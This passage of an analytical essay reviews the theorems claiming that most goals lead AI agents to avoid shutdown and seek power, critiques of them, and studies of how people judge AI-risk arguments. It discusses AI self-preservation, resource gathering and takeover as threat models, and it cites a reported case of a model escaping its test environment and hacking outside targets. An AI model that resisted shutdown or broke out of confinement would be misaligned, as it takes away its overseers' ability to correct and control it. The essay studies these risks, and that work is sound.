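which comes to about 8.7 million expected deaths. That is nearly eleven times what the reader's favoured estimate implies, and almost all of it comes from the estimate the reader thinks is probably wrong. It would therefore be a mistake to ignore the higher figure just because it is unlikely to be correct. But the one-in-ten is a judgment too, and a reader who lowered it to one in a thousand would get about 880,000, barely more than the original 800,000.

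## Power-seeking theorems in arguments about AI risk

The coherence argument needs a separate reason to think expected-utility maximisers will resist shutdown and gather resources. Omohundro offered examples, such as the chess-playing robot. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) sought a general proof. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* showed that in many simple model worlds, most goals favour actions that keep more options open, which often include staying switched on.

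### One end state against three

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left button shuts it down for good, and the right button lets it choose among three other end states. The agent cares only about the reward of the state it ends up in. We don't know the rewards, so we draw all four independently from the same continuous distribution.

Ties then have no chance of happening, and each state is equally likely to have the largest reward. Shutdown has it one time in four, so the right button is better with probability 3/4. With n end states behind the right button,

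$$P(\text{right is better})=\frac{n}{n+1},$$

so 99 end states would make the right button better 99% of the time. The agent doesn't dislike shutdown in this calculation. Each of the three states behind the right button also has only a one-in-four chance of being the best.

The probability depends on drawing the rewards independently. If the three states behind the right button are so alike that they always get the same reward, there are only two rewards to compare, and the probability falls to 1/2.

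### What "most reward functions" means

A reward function is a rule that gives each state a reward. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't rely on one particular way of drawing rewards, so they counted rearrangements. There are 24 ways to assign four different numbers, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, to the four end states. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and a state behind the right button gets it in the other 18. So three quarters of the rearrangements favour the right button, whichever four different numbers are used.

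Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the rearrangements. When they write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean it never loses such a vote. They don't mean that it holds for most of the reward functions people are likely to write, and they warn in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others.

In a larger world, where the agent moves around and collects rewards as it goes, there are too many cases to count, so Turner and colleagues use symmetry instead. Suppose that the things the agent can do after going right include a copy of everything it can do after going left. We can then pair up states so that swapping each pair turns every path on the left into a path on the right. Take any reward function that makes left strictly better, and swap the rewards within each pair. Right is now better, because it offers whatever made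 left better before. Two different reward functions stay different after the swap, so each one that favors left is matched with its own counterpart that favors right. At least as many reward functions therefore favor right as favor left.

In the example with two buttons, swapping the rewards of shutdown and one other end state matches the 6 votes for left with 6 of the 18 votes for right. This proves only that right gets at least half the votes, although it actually gets three quarters. But the argument doesn't require counting all the votes.

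The main result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so that rewards on the way to an end state don't matter. An agent that maximises only its next reward gains nothing from keeping later options open. Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with Pac-Man. If a ghost catches him, he stays in a single "game over" state forever, but if he escapes, he can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour escape, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

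The same theorem implies that a robot will tend not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room, or in any other particular spot. Shutdown is different only because the robot can pass through the centre of the room and move on, but can't come back from being shut down.

### What "power" means

In ordinary speech, power often means power over other people. Turner and colleagues define it as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their formula for the power of a state s is

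$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, and V* is the total reward the agent would collect from there if it acted as well as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. 𝔼 is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward, and the fraction at the front turns the total back into a reward per step.

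With independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down is stuck with one random reward, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can still choose among three end states gets the best of three random rewards, which averages 3/4. This equals the probability in the two-button example only because the rewards are spread evenly. The formula doesn't include other agents, so Pac-Man counts as seeking power when he dodges a ghost.

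Even in the model, the action that gives the agent more power isn't always the best one. In one of the paper's examples, going north lets the agent reach any of three end states, while going north-east leads more directly to two of them. Going north gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but it is best for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour unless the end state that only north reaches is the best one.

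### Agents that don't choose optimally

Real AI systems rarely find the best possible way to act. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that they do. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a list of how much each outcome is worth, and returns a choice. Suppose that for every setting that leads the procedure to choose death, n different swaps each produce a setting that leads to survival, and that all the resulting settings are distinct. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

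In the simplified Pac-Man, the only outcomes are a ghost, a cherry and an apple, worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The ghost is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit is in the other four. The same reasoning restores the full figure of 3/4 for the two buttons, because shutdown's reward can be swapped with any of three others.

This covers a surprisingly wide range of procedures. A Pac-Man that picks an outcome at random also survives two times out of three. One that always picks the outcome worth least survives in four of the six orders, which is the same proportion. Neither has any interest in power, although the paper's title might suggest otherwise. A procedure that chooses death whatever its setting is not covered, because no swap changes its choice.

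The result also depends on whether the settings assign value to outcomes or to actions. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the character will die unless it climbs down the ladder. An agent that values outcomes usually climbs down, because it can reach more outcomes if it stays alive. But an agent that assigns a separate value to each action and picks the highest will choose one of the other four actions, and die, in 4/5 of the rearrangements of those values. So the counting argument can favour survival or death in the same situation. Applying it to a real system requires knowing whether changes to the system's training redirect it toward different outcomes or just different actions.

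Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be easier to redirect, because people want general systems they can use for many tasks. That seems reasonable, but it is a prediction about technology and not part of the theorem.

### Goals that fit the training

Training shapes a system's goal, so that goal won't be typical of all possible goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is the end of the level behave identically while the coin stays there. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

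Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on but can't return to any state it saw in training. Training hasn't determined the rewards of the new states, so rearranging those rewards gives another goal that fits the training equally well. Suppose shutdown is best under one of these goals. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly, so shutdown's reward must be larger than any of theirs. Swapping it with one of them makes carrying on better. If there are n such states, at least n/(n+1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90% if there are nine.

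Two of the assumptions considerably favor survival. One is that shutdown gives a reward only once. If each reward counts 1% less for every step of delay, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the agent would choose shutdown only if its one-time reward were more than 100. The other is that rewards are never negative. If continuing gave −1 at every step and shutdown gave 0, the agent would shut down immediately to avoid a total of −100.

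Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks it at random from all the goals that fit the training. They list both among their simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely these are to hold. The theorem might no longer apply if developers had practised shutdown with the agent during training, because training would have helped to determine how much the agent values shutdown. But that wouldn't prove that the agent would accept shutdown in unfamiliar circumstances.

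### The bridging premises

To get from these theorems to a claim that real AI systems will seek power over people, one needs at least three bridging premises.

| Bridging premise | What the 2019 paper assumes or defines | What the later theorems change |
|---|---|---|
| Trained systems choose roughly as the model's agents do | The agent acts optimally in a finite world that it can observe completely | Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with the condition that swapping settings can redirect the agent |
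| Their goals are typical of the class being counted | Every rearrangement of a reward function gets an equal vote | Krakovna and Kramar count only goals that fit the training, but give those equal votes |
| "Power" in the model means power over people | Power is the ability to achieve a range of goals | Nothing |

Turner and colleagues acknowledge all three gaps. They write that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though this may be hard. They say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others. In their conclusion, they warn that the results don't mathematically prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

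But the same discussion contains a stronger passage about a hypothetical real-world agent. The passage includes the claim that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", and the conjecture that such agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Someone citing the paper can find support for either a cautious or an alarming summary.

### Thorstad's objections

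Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to these theorems and to an earlier one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares. He thinks they need to support the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The claim that power would be useful to these agents is much weaker. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

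He calls his first challenge premise shifting. The theorems by Turner and his co-authors are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and neither amounts to disempowering humanity. An AI system might avoid shutdown by being so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. Getting from either one to disempowerment requires the third bridging premise, which seems the most serious problem because none of the theorems addresses it.

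Another challenge, about designer neutrality, is that people don't choose reward functions by shuffling them. Similarly, most rearrangements of a phone number's digits would reach the wrong person, but callers usually get through. A defender can answer that writing a good reward function is much harder than dialling a number, and that training may produce a different goal anyway. Both points may well be right, but they are claims about how people build AI systems, which the theorem doesn't help to establish.

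Thorstad also objects that the models leave out moral understanding and motivation, an omission he calls amorality. This looks like a special case of designer neutrality. A reward function can give a terrible score to every state in which people have lost control. The vote counts that function, but it also counts its rearrangements, many of which give the terrible scores to harmless states. So the model can represent a moral agent, but it gives us no reason to think such an agent is likely or unlikely.

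The "wise fool" challenge is that the models treat an agent as clever enough to defeat humanity but simple enough to describe with basic reinforcement learning. This is less convincing as an objection to the original theorem, because an optimal policy can be as sophisticated as the problem requires, and the theorem describes which actions earn the most reward, not how the agent finds them. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that a system trained with a reward may develop internal processes far more complex than the reward. That makes its behaviour harder to predict from a theorem about rewards.

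Thorstad's remaining challenge in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), threat durability, is that some of the dangers in the models are easy to fix. In his example, the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere in the model, so the theorem now implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

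In the example with two buttons, suppose we replace shutdown with 30 dream states, each with its own independent reward. The right button is then best with probability only 3/33, or about 9%. If all the dreams get the same reward because they are equally good, the probability goes back to 3/4. The calculation doesn't determine which assumption about the rewards is right.

A defender of the theorem can reply that no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting, while outcomes in the outside world do differ. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but thinks that making it means giving up the counting argument. This is mostly right. One could still count only the outcomes that matter to the agent, but that requires knowing something about its goal, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to work without that knowledge. Dreamland is therefore more useful as a test of the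 argument than as a proposal for controlling AI.

The 2026 paper also argues that rearrangements are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. If it values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of those values would have made it do something else. The theorem could still matter if small changes in training were likely to turn one rearrangement into another, but such changes might equally well alter all the values slightly and leave shutdown on top.

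None of this shows that AI systems will be safe, and Thorstad's more positive evidence is thin. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model could recognise an obviously bad plan, but a system may act differently when pursuing a goal than its answers suggest.

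### Assuming less and proving less

According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has found that if we assume little about how people design an AI system, we can predict only that it will tend to preserve its options, keep its current goals and leave less to chance. Even the tendency to preserve options need not lead it to disempower people, because disempowering them could leave it with fewer agents to interact with and so close off some options.

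*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that a theorem with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. A theorem that covers almost any agent will probably establish little about what those agents do, so a more alarming conclusion will probably require assumptions that fewer agents meet.

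The same paper still finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals. It expects the idea to predict behaviour better if AI systems have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. One possible reason is that a small gain in power may not be worth what an agent would have to give up for it, whereas total control might let it achieve almost everything it wants. If so, the prediction depends a good deal on what opportunities people leave open, which is another thing that can't be learned from a theorem.

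### Should people cite the theorem to persuade others?

In 2021, before most of this philosophical work, a commenter on a forum for AI safety researchers argued that people shouldn't use Turner and colleagues' paper for outreach. The commenter, who had spent more than 40 hours reading and discussing the paper, especially objected to citing it as a formal proof of a core argument about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want).

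The paper contains about 19 non-trivial definitions that build on one another, by the critic's count, but no simple description of the worlds to which its main claim applies. The only specific goal it covers is survival. The critic also pointed out that the second version had presented resource acquisition as the consequence of a theorem, while the then-current version only conjectured it. The critic later added that the lack of explanation and some of the informal claims made the theorems seem more impressive than they were.

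Turner disagreed strongly with most of this. He replied that the paper already warned readers about its limits and that he had hedged more carefully than most work he could recall. He still agreed with the advice about citing the paper, and thought it had been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different, but he no longer thought it needed saying. The two agreed that the paper was not a formal proof of a core alignment argument but disagreed about whether readers were likely to think it was.

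The critic's only example was a prominent sceptic of AI-risk arguments who seemed to have taken an early version of the paper as a formal statement of the idea that power is useful for most goals. Turner answered that he had since talked to this person about the newer results and their limitations. Nobody in the exchange had measured what readers believed before and after seeing the paper, or compared its effect with that of a plain-English version of the argument. The theorems may also have made some readers more careful by showing them exactly which assumptions they needed.

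There is better evidence that the paper was hard to apply. The critic described a car that is driving down a one-way street and can stop at any of five places but can't go back. If each place has an independent reward, the first is the best with probability 1/5, so driving past it is right four times out of five, even though that gives up an option. Turner agreed that one of his theorem's conditions failed here and that the paper should have explained this better. He also pointed out, correctly, that most reward functions still favour avoiding the last place, which stood for shutdown, because it is the best only one time in five.

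They also argued about randomness. Suppose one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random and its position is part of the state. Pac-Man then can't be sure of settling in any one state while he is alive. Death is perfectly stable, so no outcome in which he survives is an exact copy of it, and the symmetry argument doesn't apply. Most goals probably still favour staying alive, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Turner and colleagues say in the paper that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy, but a reader who remembers only the Pac-Man example could easily miss how many cases this excludes.

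Turner and the critic disagreed even about a simple example involving a vase. The paper suggests that an agent will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it removes options. The critic objected that for every reward function that favours an intact vase, a mirror image favours a broken one, and many others favour neither. Turner replied that an agent that wants the vase broken can break it later, so the claim was only about the agent's next move. The critic was not convinced. If the author and a reader with 40 hours' experience disagree about this example, someone who has seen only the title has little chance of working out what the theorem implies about AI and humanity.

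Turner sometimes drew broader lessons from the work. In an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI research, he explained that he had written the paper to understand why an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals also tends to preserve its ability to do what people want. But he also said that his doubts about building AI to maximise an objective drew on the paper, and that he thought very few objectives would avoid a catastrophic outcome. He presented this as his opinion, and the theorem doesn't establish it, because an agent can favour an action that keeps its options open without causing a catastrophe.

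In another forum discussion, a different researcher told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies, because finding one in anything like the real world would take infinite computing power. Turner compared his model to physicists treating a cow as a sphere, which is unrealistic but a good place to start. The researcher replied that this cow had infinite weight, so the model was predicting what a black hole would do. Turner later added a note saying that the researcher had been right, and that not listening had been a serious error that made his work much less impactful. He still thought the theorems showed something interesting about the goals an agent represents internally when it plans, but no longer about optimal policies for a reward function.

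## How lay readers judge arguments about AI risk

Searches turn up no experiment in which some people read an argument about AI risk with a theorem or equation and others read it without one, so there is no direct measure of whether, or how much, coherence theorems or power-seeking theorems impress the public.

The most closely related experiment gave arguments about the ethics of AI systems a scientific or mathematical veneer. The veneer strengthened arguments against the systems, especially by changing beliefs about whether anyone could fix the ethical problems. Evidence that it helped arguments in favour of the systems was limited. Ethical faults in software differ greatly from human extinction, though, and the studies that do concern AI risk vary other things, such as the topic or tone.

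### Ten arguments about danger and one about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

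In the largest round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3%. If 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7 times in 100, so it isn't certain that the arguments had any effect. Some of the movement was probably noise, since people who answered with a slider changed their estimates more than the others, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice.

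One of the eleven arguments was a control. It had the same introduction as the rest, for an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the argument itself was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It came third for how compelling people found it and third from last for raising estimates.

People may have meant that they found the music argument compelling as an argument about music, so its rating doesn't necessarily show that they rewarded something irrelevant. The ranking is also uncertain, because every argument averaged between 2 and 3 and each had only about 45 readers. If individual ratings varied by about 1.2 points, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.35. The same uncertainty applies to the finding that the argument about capable AI systems with bad goals, the closest of the eleven to Omohundro's, raised estimates less than arguments about human processes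 getting out of control.

An appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. But as a commenter on the post pointed out, this argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. Half of the participants' estimates were above 11%, so many people who trusted the experts completely should have lowered theirs. The result therefore doesn't show that lay readers disregard authority or would be unimpressed by a theorem.

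The first round also listed counterarguments under each argument. With these included, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. A similar effect could make formal arguments less persuasive, because readers may take a theorem's stated assumptions for objections. An informal version might seem stronger because it relies on the same assumptions without mentioning them.

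### Fear, vividness and credibility

Readers can find a text less credible and still be more persuaded by it. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Apart from a control group, participants read an article about AI risk that was fearful, hopeful or a mixture of the two. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, although readers found it less credible. After reading it, 9% of people gave existential risk the highest rating, 7 out of 7, compared with 2% in the control group.

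The study used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could explain the results. Johanna also urges caution because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. Still, the pattern is a reason not to use ratings of quality to predict belief. An equation might have the opposite effect to the fearful article, making an argument look more credible but the danger feel remote.

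There is some evidence that abstract accounts of AI risk raise less concern than vivid ones. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a harm such as deepfakes or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed an individual victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Both versions increased concern, but the stories about an individual increased it by 0.06 more on the study's measure, with a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.11.

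Participants found the stories about individuals more vivid, though one caption in the post states the reverse. Vividness accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 effect. The post calls this full mediation because the remaining 0.02 was not statistically significant, but the margin of error on that remainder is about 0.06, so it could be as large as the whole effect. Other research on identifiable victims has had mixed results.

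A figure like 80 million expected deaths doesn't describe an individual victim, and a theorem about end states leaves victims out entirely. If vividness matters, formalism might make people worry less even as it makes the argument look more rigorous. The study can't confirm this, because its statistics were relevant information about real or imagined harms, and readers had no notation to decode. It also didn't test a version that left out both the statistics and the victim.

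### An evening at Harvard

The poll's participants read a short argument on their own, and a longer presentation with discussion might change more minds. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13.

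Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare what 89 attendees said before and after the event about how likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded.

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
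|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the event sound more persuasive than it was, because attendees had to choose one of seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose by about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The drop among experts comes from two people.

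Newcomers changed their estimates most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them. Their confidence in their answers also rose more, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole group. If a theorem affects lay readers at all, it might also make them more confident in an estimate, but without changing the estimate much.

The event had no control group, and the audience had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report more concern afterwards. They measured belief, confidence and whether people considered AI risk a global priority, but not how good people thought the arguments were. An increase after an hour-long talk can't show whether people responded to the reasoning, the speaker or the subject.

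*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments in which 10,800 people saw headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. According to the University of Zurich, texts about existential threats increased fears of such threats, although people remained more worried about present problems. Headlines contain hardly any argument, so the subject alone can be enough to raise fears. A study of what a theorem adds to an argument about AI risk therefore needs to compare it with the same argument in plain words rather than with no argument.

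### Do reasons persuade the public?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggest that logical arguments about existential risk have failed to engage the public because people make decisions emotionally and take cues from those around them. If so, a theorem would not persuade most people. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the least effective theme, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. But this compares topics, and testing the claim about logic would require a logical and an emotional message about the same topic.

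Research on conspiracy theories suggests that reasons do matter. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Results differed clearly from the standard conversation only when the system was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, so it seems to have persuaded people with evidence. Asking for short replies cut the length of conversations from 1,226 words to 588 without a credible difference in persuasion. These findings may not apply to arguments about AI risk, because people can check false claims about the past against records, but there are no records of what superintelligent AI will do.

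This may be why a real event was so persuasive in focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round, the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment and hacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

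Engagious gives no sample sizes and changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the difference. The finding still makes sense, because an incident in which an AI system broke out of its confinement is evidence about how real systems behave. A bridging premise needs that kind of evidence, and a theorem can't supply it. But the incident doesn't show that most AI systems would seek power, and someone who heard about both it and the theorem might wrongly think that each proved what the other left out.

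### Machine-learning researchers

Machine-learning researchers can follow most of the mathematics, so they are a useful contrast to lay readers. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) had about 28 of them read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred the more technical, less philosophical pieces. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and their least favourite was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about existential risk from power-seeking AI. Some asked for empirical evidence and complained about speculation, much as the conservatives in the focus groups wanted more than warnings.

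*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* doesn't show that mathematics persuades experts. "Technical" meant close to the subject matter and style of machine learning, and the pieces also differed in author and conclusion. A commenter observed that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, which leaves readers less to disagree with. Everyone also saw the pieces in the same order, and nobody had to say whether a piece had changed their mind. Another commenter suggested swapping the authors' names to test the effect of status, but Gates and Burns didn't expect to have the time, money or access to researchers to do this.

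In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and randomly gave each of them one of four readings, including a mainstream news article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants found an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, the most plausible and convincing. But beliefs changed little after any of the readings, and the differences between readings were not significant.

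Field thinks this shows how firmly experts hold their views, but the groups may also have been too small to reveal a difference. Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 per reading, so the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more.

Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the general idea behind the power-seeking theorems, or had only heard the name. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Yet 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, so many experts evidently accept something like the conclusion without knowing the theory.

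### Why Eriksson's result may not carry over

Eriksson's equation raised ratings by about 0.22 standard deviations, but that isn't good evidence that a theorem about AI would have the same effect on lay readers. Eriksson thought that mathematics might inspire too much awe in disciplines where most researchers haven't mastered it. This explanation is about academic culture, which people outside universities may not share. They might be more impressed than his participants because they know even less mathematics, or they might decide that a text with an equation isn't meant for them and stop reading.

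His equation was also meaningless in its context, while the theorems are relevant to the arguments in which they appear. The formula n/(n + 1) from the two-button example gives some support to the claim about shutdown, so a reader who thinks better of the argument after seeing it may be responding sensibly. But a reader could also give it too much credit, for example by mistaking a result about most reward functions for one about most AI systems. Ratings alone can't show how much of the increase is justified. Suppose that a plain argument deserves 50 points out of 100, that the theorem makes it worth 55, and that readers give it 62. Then 7 of the 12 extra points are a mistake, but nobody can measure that error without first establishing that the argument deserves 55.

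Readers of Eriksson's abstracts probably had no strong views about food-sharing in the Torres Strait. Human extinction is a more emotional and disputed subject. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, though only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Someone who already fears AI may welcome a theorem as confirmation, while someone who finds the idea ridiculous may look for a flaw in the theorem or take the notation as a sign that the writer is a crank. These reactions could cancel out, leaving the average effect of adding mathematics near zero.

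Eriksson measured perceived quality, and any effect on belief is likely to be smaller. If a theorem raised perceived quality by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived quality raised belief by 0.3 standard deviations (an invented figure), belief would rise by only 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small reliably would take about 4,400 people in each of two groups, so most of the studies above would have missed it. Small effects could still matter if millions of people read the argument.

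### The missing experiment

A good experiment could start with the two-button argument in plain English, that an AI system has more possible futures if it stays on and so will tend to avoid shutdown. Each participant would read only one of six versions, which prevents the direct comparison between texts that complicates Eriksson's result.

| Version | Example of the added text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
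| Plain argument | None | Gives a baseline |
| Non-mathematical sentence | "Researchers have also discussed this question with engineers at several large companies." | Shows the effect of extra length or apparent work |
| Theorem named in words | "Researchers have proved a theorem showing that most goals of a certain kind favour keeping options open." | Shows the effect of a proof without symbols |
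| Relevant formula | "With n equally promising alternatives, the chance that one of them beats shutdown is n/(n + 1)." | Shows the effect of mathematics that supports the argument |
| Irrelevant formula | "The average of the whole numbers from 1 to n is (n + 1)/2." | Shows the effect of notation alone |
| Theorem with its assumptions | The theorem in words, plus "This assumes that the system always chooses the best action and that every rearrangement of its goals counts equally." | Shows whether stating the assumptions changes how much credit readers give the theorem |

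The last version is longer than the others, so it needs a plain version of the same length for comparison. The researchers should also use several arguments and formulas.

Participants would rate the argument's quality and estimate how likely advanced AI is to avoid shutdown and, separately, to cause a catastrophe. They would also take a short test of mathematical skill. To measure comprehension, the researchers could ask whether the argument proves that real AI systems will avoid shutdown or only that systems meeting certain conditions will. If more people got this wrong after reading the theorem than after reading the plain argument, they would be crediting the theorem with more than it shows.

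To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For d = 0.2, that is about 390 in each group, or 2,350 for all six versions. Comparing five versions with the plain one gives chance five opportunities to produce a false result. A stricter significance level of 1% would guard against this and require about 580 people in each group, or 3,500 altogether.

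Testing whether a formula's effect depends on readers' mathematical skill makes the experiment much more expensive. Suppose a formula raises ratings by 0.2 standard deviations among the less skilled half of readers and has no effect on the other half. Detecting that difference between the halves takes about 1,570 people for each version of the argument, four times as many as detecting an effect of 0.2 among readers in general. Researchers with less money could test fewer versions or recruit only people with very high or very low skill.

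Researchers could save money by asking about beliefs before the argument as well as after. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.8, tests of belief would need only about a third as many people. But people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, as some of the 65% whose answers didn't change in the AI Impacts poll may have done. Asking only a random half of participants beforehand would show whether this is a problem.

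The researchers should also test an argument for the opposite conclusion. Thorstad's Dreamland would work well, because there the same method of counting favours a system that stays where it can do no harm. If formulas help both arguments equally, readers are probably responding to the mathematics. If formulas help only the conclusion a reader already believed, the reader may be using them as an excuse for that belief.

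A fall in belief when the text states the theorem's assumptions would be the hardest result to interpret. Readers might have understood for the first time how much the argument depends on those assumptions, in which case more people should answer the comprehension question correctly. If comprehension stayed the same, readers may just have taken the assumptions as a list of objections, as participants in the AI Impacts poll seem to have done with the counterarguments.
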